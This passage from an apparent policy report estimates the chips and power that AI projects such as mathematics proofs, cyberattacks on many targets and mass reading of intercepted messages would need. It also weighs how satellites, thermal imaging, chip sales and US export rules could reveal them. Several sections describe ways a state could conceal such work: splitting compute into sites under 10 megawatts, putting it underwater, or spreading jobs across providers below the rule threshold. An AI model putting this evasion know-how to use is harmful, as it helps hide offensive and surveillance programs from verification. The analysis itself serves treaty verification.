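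If all 4,000 problems took as much compute as the average result, the project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or 200,000 to 2 million chip-hours at $2 each. OpenAI hasn't said how long the project ran, but over 30 days it would have kept 280 to 2,800 chips busy. The total could be much higher if the model worked longer on the roughly nine in ten problems that gave no published result. At least one of the most important results also took more compute than the average. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

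The largest of these short projects came a month earlier, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that up to 10,000 agents took part, that OpenAI researchers passed useful ideas between groups of agents, and that the computing probably cost millions of dollars. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which says that the agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started and that a computer-checkable version took another 17 hours. The agents also worked on the other open Millennium problems, so only part of the cost was for Navier–Stokes.

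If the bill was $5 million, it would cover 2.5 million chip-hours, or 28,000 chips running for 88 hours. Those chips would draw 28 megawatts, much more than in the other cases, but for less than four days.

| Project | Length | Chip-hours, from tokens written | Chip-hours, from cost | Average power, from cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | 60 hours | undisclosed | 50,000 | 0.8 MW |
| AES attack (7 rounds) | about a week | 560 | 50,000 | 0.3 MW |
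| DNA search | 21.5 hours | 120 | 11,000 | 0.5 MW |
| 4,000 mathematics problems | 30 days (assumed) | 2,200 to 44,000 | 200,000 to 2 million | 0.3 to 2.8 MW |
| Navier–Stokes and other problems | 88 hours | 88,000 | 2.5 million | 28 MW |

The token column assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and chips running at 10% of peak performance. For Navier–Stokes, it also assumes that all 10,000 agents wrote 50 tokens a second throughout. Even at the higher figures, the Navier–Stokes effort would use about 2.7×10^24 FLOP with chips at 30% of peak, or about 0.5% of the 5×10^26 FLOP training run.

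### What a million agents need

A sustained program can be measured by the number of agents it runs continuously. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 3 million words a day. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, this takes 50 × 2×10^11, or 10^13 FLOP/s. An H100 running at 10% of its 16-bit peak supplies 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for ten such agents, so each agent needs a tenth of a chip and about 100 watts. A million agents need 100,000 H100s and 100 megawatts, excluding the chips and power needed to process the text they read.

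Reading could easily take more compute than writing. If each agent reads 50 tokens for every one it writes, and prefill runs at 40% of peak, each agent needs another 1.25 chips without caching. A million agents would then need 1.35 gigawatts for reading and writing together. If a cache covers 90% of the reading, the total falls to about 225 megawatts. A program's software may therefore affect its power draw more than the number of agents does.

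The power needed also depends on utilization. At 5% of peak, the writing alone would take 200 megawatts, and at 20% it would take 50. A program with a million agents can fill large batches, which should raise utilization. But very long histories take up memory, so fewer agents fit on each chip.

API prices imply a much higher figure. At $100 per million output tokens, an agent writing 50 tokens a second costs $18 an hour, and a million of them would cost about $158 billion a year. That would pay for 9 million H100s at $2 an hour each. The number actually needed is probably far lower, for the same reasons as in the AES case. But a state planning such a program would want its own hardware to avoid paying API prices. At $2 an hour, the 225,000 H100s in the cached example cost about $4 billion a year.

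### Programs that run every day

Few government tasks need a million agents. The following examples use the same model and utilization figures, with workloads chosen to show the scale.

Among strategically important tasks, automated AI research is the most likely to need a lot of compute, because its agents have to test their ideas. If a national laboratory ran 100,000 research agents around the clock, the agents would need about 22,500 H100s with good caching. If each agent also kept one H100 busy on average with experiments, such as training small models, the experiments would need another 100,000 H100s. The program would then draw more than 120 megawatts, four-fifths of it for experiments. A laboratory that already has the chips could start by assigning agents to the experiments its human researchers now run, and its total power draw would hardly change.

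Hacking many targets takes little compute. A budget of 100 million tokens for each real target, over three times the minimum for AISI's simulated network attack, comes to 56 chip-hours per target. This overstates the compute because it counts every token as if the model had written it. Thesis9's estimate of $50 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run is in line with that figure, since $50 buys 25 chip-hours. An agency that attacked 10,000 targets in a month would need about 770 chips, or 7,700 if defenders made each attack take ten times as much compute. Attacking a million targets a month at 100 million tokens each would take 77,000 chips and 77 megawatts.

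The compute needed to process intercepted material depends on the amount of text, and most of it goes to reading. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, from each of 10 million people, and a model reads everything and writes notes a tenth as long. This takes about 580 chips for reading and 230 for writing, which together draw 0.8 megawatts. Doing the same for a billion people takes 81,000 chips and 81 megawatts, not counting the conversion of speech to text.

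The agency could save most of that by screening the text first. If a small model with 10 billion active parameters reads the billion people's messages and passes 1% of them to the large model, the total drops to about 6,600 chips. The small model will miss things that the large one would have caught, so the agency has to decide how many misses it can accept.

Military decision support has far fewer users. Ten thousand staff officers with ten agents each, all working continuously, would need about 22,500 chips with good caching, or 23 megawatts. An army would want this capacity ready for a crisis, so much of it would sit idle or do other work in peacetime. A burst of planning that simulated a campaign 10,000 times in a day, at 10 million written tokens per simulation, would take about 2,300 chips. It isn't clear that a general staff would gain much from a million simulations. No checker can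 pick out the plan that would work, so extra simulations are worth less than extra attempts at a proof.

### Commercial customers of the same size

Routine work at a business can use as many tokens as any of the short projects. If each of a software company's 1,000 programmers runs one agent at 50 tokens a second for six hours every working day, the agents write about 23 billion tokens in a month of 21 working days. That is 23 times the output of the AES attack, more than 100 times the total for the DNA search, and within the 4 to 80 billion tokens that Leech and colleagues' estimate implies for all 4,000 mathematics problems. A company with 10,000 such programmers would pass the top of that range in less than two weeks.

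OpenAI's figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem comes to 12,000 hours for 4,000 problems, which 1,000 subscribers would use in a month if each had it think for 12 hours. OpenAI sells this service to anyone who pays. Anthropic's figure of $100,000 for the HAWK attack is also the price a customer would pay, so a foreign agency that could open an account under another name might buy the compute for a project of that size without using any chips in its own country. The provider would see the prompts and might refuse them, but satellite images and import records would not reveal the project.

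The sustained programs use a lot of compute for one customer, but a much smaller share of the industry's total. A million agents write 50 million tokens a second, which is 0.25% of the 20 billion a second that Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of two recent Nvidia systems could generate with 8,000-token prompts. With good caching, the agents need 225,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder reported worldwide. In a country with a tenth of the world's chips, they would take up 15%, which is harder to spare.

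### Which uses an outsider could miss

Suppose outsiders could find every AI site of 10 megawatts or more, the size of Koopmanschap and Barten's example with the cooling towers, but no smaller ones. A task that needs less power could then run unnoticed in a dedicated building.

The HAWK and AES attacks and the DNA search fall below that floor by a factor of ten or more, even on the estimates from cost. So does the year of 100 cryptographic projects. The mathematics run falls below it if OpenAI took a month, and a state could stay below it by working that slowly. The Navier–Stokes effort, at 28 megawatts, is above the floor only because OpenAI finished in 88 hours. Spread over 30 days, the same 2.5 million chip-hours need 3,500 chips. No plausible improvement in counting data centers would reveal projects like these, because a developer could stay below a lower floor by taking longer.

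A sustained program can't hide by postponing work, because the work piles up. The million agents, the 100,000 AI researchers with their experiments, the full reading of a billion people's messages, and a hacking campaign against a million targets a month would each need far more than 10 megawatts every day. Outsiders could in principle see that capacity, though they would have to work out what it was for. The military staff system is above the 10-megawatt floor at full load but could be below it on an ordinary day. The hardware needed to hack 10,000 targets a month, or to read the messages of 10 million people, would fit in a small building.

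Some of these programs will become easier to hide. If a model with 10 billion active parameters could do the work of the one with 100 billion, the largest hacking and interception programs would each need about 8 megawatts and drop below the floor. The million agents would still need more than 20 megawatts. The AI research program would shrink least, because most of its chips run experiments, and a laboratory that could run each experiment with less compute would probably run more of them.

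## What outsiders can see of data centers

A sustained program that needs tens of megawatts has to house, power and cool its chips. Much of the equipment for this stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and analysts use the images to estimate how much computing a building can hold.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. It usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or databases, then looks for it in satellite images. Three kinds of equipment together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. In China, operators often enclose the substation in a building, so analysts look for the cables coming out of it. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images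 that are coarse but show cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

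IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

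Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors can come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

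Even a correct count of cooling equipment can lead an analyst with no other evidence to overestimate a data center's computing capacity. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their modeled capacity is 210.5 megawatts, almost the same as the figure in a permit document. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building there at only 79 megawatts of IT power. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling.

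Documents help catch such errors. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though at the largest sites it can be much lower. Utilities and grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Few such documents, if any, would be available for a foreign government's secret site.

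The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The type matters because newer chips can do more computing with the same power. Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects a fifth building, due in 2028, to hold about 400,000 with the same 79 megawatts. If Google put the newer chips in the old building, the building's computing capacity could rise tenfold without any change to the cooling towers.

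### Images against announcements

Experts disagree about how much satellite images can contribute. Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that the images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts can't easily extract the number, type or power use of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images can't show chips but argues that they are valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

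Its main example is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before was consistent with this. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025 and later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

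The study also examined xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for a planned substation. A third substation looked about the same size in images, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced that amount. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, while the site's published capacity was 300.

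According to the study, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. Analysts who find a site early therefore get long notice of new capacity. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations can also show how many rows of racks the builder plans. Little changes on the outside after construction ends, and the study concludes that ordinary images are much better for monitoring construction than for monitoring ongoing operations.

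### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, discloses much less than an American company would, so its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of these methods. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left it out and counted four buildings with dense cooling.

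Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a dated record of each building. Together, the two sources allow the whole calculation to be followed:

| Step | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling supports in four buildings | 286 MW | Cooling equipment in images |
| IT power after allowing for empty racks | 216 MW | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger area |
| IT power of the three buildings in operation | 170 MW | Finished construction and moving fans |
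| Chips in those three buildings | 113,000 | Huawei's chip sales over time |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's performance figures |

The chips are about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does the work of about 0.76 H100s, so the 910Cs account for nearly all the capacity. Cottier and Bye checked these numbers against Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have taken about 11% of all 910Cs, which they consider plausible.

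The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is about four times the bottom. Some of the programs described earlier would need far fewer chips than that. Hacking 10,000 targets a month, for example, would take about 770 chips, and Huawei could add or remove that many without affecting the estimate. But a million agents would need 225,000 H100s with good caching, nearly three times the capacity of the whole site.

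Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a different site from the Memphis one that the Federation of American Scientists studied, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity but only 5.6 times its power, because its chips provide about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. An analyst who applied the rule of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent to Horinger's 170 megawatts would estimate 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the site.

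Horinger is still one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger's growth has been easy to follow. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and the second and third followed in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start by late December.

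### How much goes unseen

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's catalog covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten cited an earlier count in which only 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips were at cataloged sites. On December 3, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% is a share of chips and the 46% is a share of capacity, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the catalog has clearly grown a lot.

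The capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is not necessarily secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, has covered the United States most thoroughly, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says many sites below 100 megawatts could be missing. Other ways of finding chips, such as tracing sales, can show that the chips exist but not which building they are in.

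Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless consider satellite images reliable for identifying data centers as small as 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size. Their figure comes from a single experiment by Clymer (2025), who built a program to recognize data centers in images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

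A floor near that size makes physical sense because the large cooling towers that make a data center conspicuous are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also much easier than finding one somewhere in a country. If analysts ran a program like Clymer's on a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of those that weren't data centers, they would have about 10,000 false leads to check. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. If a state announces nothing, the smallest data center that public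 researchers can find in practice is probably well above 10 megawatts.

Many of the sites that analysts did find would be ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount because it missed Chinese facilities and many companies' own facilities. There were between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Analysts could also mistake cryptocurrency mines for AI data centers. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

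A state could also deliberately hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. An obvious way to hide inference compute is to split the chips among several sites. Ten 1-megawatt sites could run the same million separate attempts at a problem as one 10-megawatt site, and each would need only as much cooling as a hotel.

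The computers could also be put under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether satellites would detect the warm water they discharge. Satellites have tracked the plume from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases its water at the surface. A data center would release much less heat, and at a greater depth. Satellites could still photograph the ships and onshore construction during installation.

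### Whether a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months, so analysts look for signs of activity. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied mainly on spinning fans. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Epoch AI also saw what looked like water vapor above some of the cooling towers, and cars parked in front of one building. These clues are modest because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, images don't show how fast a fan is turning, and cars show only that staff are probably there.

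Thermal images measure heat more directly. A building at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, with a planned capacity of 50 megawatts, had reportedly been operating since October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over it on March 9, 2026. All the cooling units were in place on the roof but uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that nobody had switched the building on. SynMax sells these surveys, so it has an interest in the result, though a large data center could hardly run with its cooling off. A foreign state can keep drones out of its airspace, so outsiders would have to rely on satellites there.

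The British company SatVu sells thermal images taken from orbit. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which active chillers and transformers could be distinguished from dormant ones. The image was about two years old, although SatVu (2025) described it as showing near-real-time activity. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that it came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, and the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* dates the end of that satellite's operations to December 2023. The image shows what the sensor can distinguish, but when SatVu released it, the company had no satellite in orbit that could have taken a new one.

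SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-2 launched in March 2026 and began commercial work by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from another satellite, HotSat-3, in December. *SatVu*, a page from the image reseller UP42, lists 3.5-meter pixels, day and night modes, and one visit a day to any place on Earth. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring regardless of weather, but UP42's terms require customers to accept at least 25% cloud cover with a standard order and any amount with a priority order.

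One thermal image covers about 16 square kilometers. Covering China would take some 600,000 of them, so the method is much better suited to observing known sites than to finding new ones. Ordinary satellite photography covers far more ground. The company Planet has about 200 satellites that can photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

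One satellite visit a day is enough to learn within a week or so that a new building has started up, if the sky is reasonably clear, but it can easily miss a short project. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours, long enough for three or four images, any of which might have shown only clouds. HotSat-2 also passes over a place at about the same local times each day, so its images show little of what happens in between. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* describes a planned constellation of nine satellites with 10 to 20 visits a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, and the more frequent visits could make it possible to test this.

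Heat is also better evidence of whether a data center is running than of how heavily it is loaded. A chiller's temperature depends on the weather and the equipment's design as well as the load, so a change from 60% to 80% of capacity would be much harder to establish than a change from zero to 60%.

### The same heat from different work

Even a perfect measurement of a site's heat would not show what the chips are doing. The Rockdale image was of a bitcoin mine, and busy AI chips would have warmed the chillers in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unlikely that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others at all. Dense cooling narrows the possibilities, but Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training and inference with large models. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many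 kinds of users.

Analysts often don't know which company uses a data center, even in the United States, where they have permits and company reports to work from. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks its guess about the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies and often keep secret which sites they use.

The amount of compute used per task is even harder for outsiders to determine. Suppose that all of Horinger's chips ran a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of their 16-bit peak, the assumptions used earlier for writing tokens. They would produce about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. That could be 3.5 billion chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 35,000 attempts to break into computer networks, each using 100 million tokens. The site would have the same chips and need the same cooling in both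 cases, so a thermal image would look much the same.

A government could also take over a tenth of the site's chips. If those chips had been serving customers at a similar load, outsiders would see no change in the fans and chillers. If they had been idle, the site's power draw would rise by at most a tenth of its capacity. That is half the width of the 60 to 80% range that Epoch AI gives for the average use of AI data centers. Much finer power measurements might distinguish some kinds of work, but they require access to the site or its electricity supply.

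## What chip purchases and locations show

Sales records often show the type of chip and the company that bought it, which satellite images can't. Inference favors a different balance of hardware from training, but a shift in a state's purchases toward chips that suit inference doesn't necessarily mean it plans to rely on test-time scaling. Those chips are also useful for training, and companies want them to serve their own customers.

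### Why fast memory matters

Prefill is limited by how fast a chip can do arithmetic, while decode spends most of its time moving data. Each decode step reads the model's weights and every user's cached history but produces only one new token per user, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to meet US export limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Those limits were based mainly on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia cut the H20's to about 15% of the H100's, but gave the chip more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

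Suppose the 30-billion-parameter example model stores each weight in one byte and uses all its weights for every token. The weights take up 30 gigabytes. Suppose also that each user's history takes up 1 gigabyte. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and 66 histories. Each decode step reads all of it, which takes 24 milliseconds at 4 terabytes a second, and produces one token for each user:

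tokens per second = users × memory bandwidth ÷ data read per step

That comes to 2,750 tokens a second. The arithmetic for 66 tokens takes only about 13 milliseconds, so even the H20's relatively slow processor is idle for part of each step while data loads. The table repeats the calculation for three other Nvidia chips, including the A100 from 2020, and adds reading speed at 40% of peak.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens written per second | Prompt tokens read per second |
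|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 1,250 | 4,200 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 2,090 | 13,200 |
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 2,750 | 2,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 3,780 | 13,200 |

The H20 generates about 30% more text than the H100, and the older A100 generates 60% as much as the H100. These are maximum outputs, and they depend on the length of the histories. If each history took up a tenth as much memory, the chips could serve hundreds of users at once, the H20's output would be limited by its arithmetic speed, and the H100 would generate about four times as much text as the H20.

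The H20 is weak at reading prompts, which agents do a lot. If an agent reads 50 tokens for each one it writes and a cache covers 90% of the tokens it reads, an H100 does more than three times as much work as an H20. If the cache covers 99%, the H100 does only about 20% more. An operator with both chips can also use H100s to read prompts and H20s to write. In the 90% case, one H100 could read prompts fast enough to keep about one H20 busy.

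### What still needs large racks

Many large models fit in a single server. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on eight H20s but not in the 640 on eight H100s. A server with eight H20s, each rated at 400 watts, draws about 6 kilowatts before cooling by Epoch AI's formula, which many ordinary air-cooled data centers can supply. Nvidia's racks of 72 recent chips draw more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling.

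Small groups of chips are slow, however. When many people use DeepSeek V3 at once, their tokens use different parts of the model, so the chips must read nearly all 700 gigabytes of it at each step. Eight H20s take 22 milliseconds to do this, which limits each user to about 46 tokens a second. Sixty-four H20s could do it in under 3 milliseconds and generate up to about 370 tokens a second for each user, but only if very fast links connect them, because the chips exchange results many times for every token.

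A chatbot company may need the larger group's speed because its customers are impatient. A state making thousands of separate attempts at a problem could accept 46 tokens a second. But a single agent that had to write 10 million tokens in sequence would take two and a half days at that rate, compared with about eight hours on the larger group.

Linked chips also have an advantage when histories are long or models are very large. If a gigabyte holds 8,000 tokens of history, a 128,000-token history takes 16 gigabytes, and the H20 in the example has room for only four users. Its output then falls from 2,750 tokens a second to about 170. Linked chips can share one copy of the weights, which leaves more memory for histories. A model with several trillion weights wouldn't fit in an eight-chip server.

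Some chips built only for inference need more linking than general-purpose chips. The American company Groq puts very fast memory on the processor itself, but only about 230 megabytes per chip, so the 30-gigabyte example model would have to be spread over more than 130 of them.

### China's inference chips

China's supply of Nvidia chips has depended on US policy as much as on Chinese demand. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

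Few H200s followed. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November Nvidia said it would stop selling the chip in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

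Chinese companies are meanwhile using domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on December 1 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The software already handles heavy user traffic. On the Ascend 950DT, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). The system had probably cached most of the text, because the wait was so short for requests of that length. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

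The 950DT is still well behind its foreign competition. *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 中财网, reported that the chip reached 94% of a rival chip's speed when serving few users, but only 42% of the rival's total output speed and 33% of its input-processing speed. A buyer who can get enough 950DTs can make up the difference by using more electricity and more chips, about three for each rival chip when processing input.

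DeepSeek and Huawei both have commercial reasons to keep working together. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

### Chip mix as a warning indicator

If a state's chip purchases shifted toward fast memory and away from arithmetic, the reason could be preparation for test-time scaling on strategic problems or ordinary commercial demand, since companies that serve a popular model would buy the same chips. 中财网 put the revenue from V4.1 Flash at about 118 yuan, or roughly $17, per chip per hour. At anything near that rate, a company has a strong incentive to buy as many chips as it can run.

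Export rules also affect the mix of chips. Chinese buyers chose H20s because the United States permitted them, though many would have preferred a chip with faster arithmetic. The growth in Ascend purchases since then reflects both US restrictions and Chinese industrial policy. Prices are also hard to interpret. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had risen to $2.8 million. Tighter supply could explain the increase even if state demand had not grown.

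Inference chips can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, called rollouts, and a program scores them and adjusts the model's weights. Generating a hundred solutions to a problem takes the same computation whether a laboratory keeps the best one or trains on all of them. Different sites can generate rollouts and send them to the site that trains the model. An analyst who labels fast-memory chips "inference only" could therefore underestimate a state's capacity for training.

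Manufacturers don't cleanly separate training chips from inference chips either. Huawei designed the 950DT for both decode and training. Huawei intends the 950PR, which has the same processor but slower memory, for prefill and recommendation systems. Amazon named its Inferentia chips for inference and its Trainium chips for training, but it also uses Trainium to serve models.

Even chips used only for inference can allow more training. Financial analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect Ascend chips to take over DeepSeek's user traffic and free its Nvidia chips for developing new models. In that case, a surge in inference hardware would precede a new training run. The analysts also expect developers of other Chinese models to adapt their software to Ascend, so orders should rise even if the government has no program.

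### Location as a warning indicator

A data center's location is weak evidence of its purpose, because inference can run close to its users or far away. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a data center 2,000 kilometers from a user adds a round-trip delay of roughly 20 milliseconds, which is small compared with DeepSeek's 277-millisecond wait. A company can serve a chatbot from a remote province where power is cheap, and a state can run its AI agents in a commercial building in the capital.

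A delivery of thousands of chips to a weapons laboratory would be much stronger evidence, because it would identify the user. But the government could avoid such a delivery by renting from a domestic cloud company, whose chip purchases would look like ordinary expansion.

### Rented chips abroad

A state's companies may also use chips that never enter the country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, filled Southeast Asian data centers with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them remotely to Chinese technology companies. A count by location would assign those chips to countries such as Malaysia.

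Chinese companies have also acquired chips for use abroad. An industry source quoted in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked entities outside China while the rules were unclear. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that exporters need a license to supply such entities, a requirement that dates from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. James reported that in the legal H200 sales, each Chinese buyer could get up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Two such allowances would come close to the 225,000 H100s that a million agents need with good caching.

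A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers remote use of advanced chips as well as their shipment. Exporters need a license to supply these chips to a data center anywhere if they know the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to limit both training and running advanced models. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

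The rule could also show US officials which Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute, which satellites can't do. Data centers that serve companies in the listed countries must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). But a customer's name and headquarters don't reveal whether the customer is working for a government agency.

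Small projects can stay below the threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That number of H100s could complete the HAWK attack in 66 hours at the upper estimate of 50,000 chip-hours. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers, but a customer could run separate attempts at a problem through several unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each.

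The rule also changes the baseline for judging chip purchases. Data centers already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese laboratories may shift to training in China and running inference overseas. If they do, much of China's growth in inference will appear in other countries' totals. A surge in chip purchases inside China in early 2027 could simply replace canceled rentals.

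### What sales and ownership records establish

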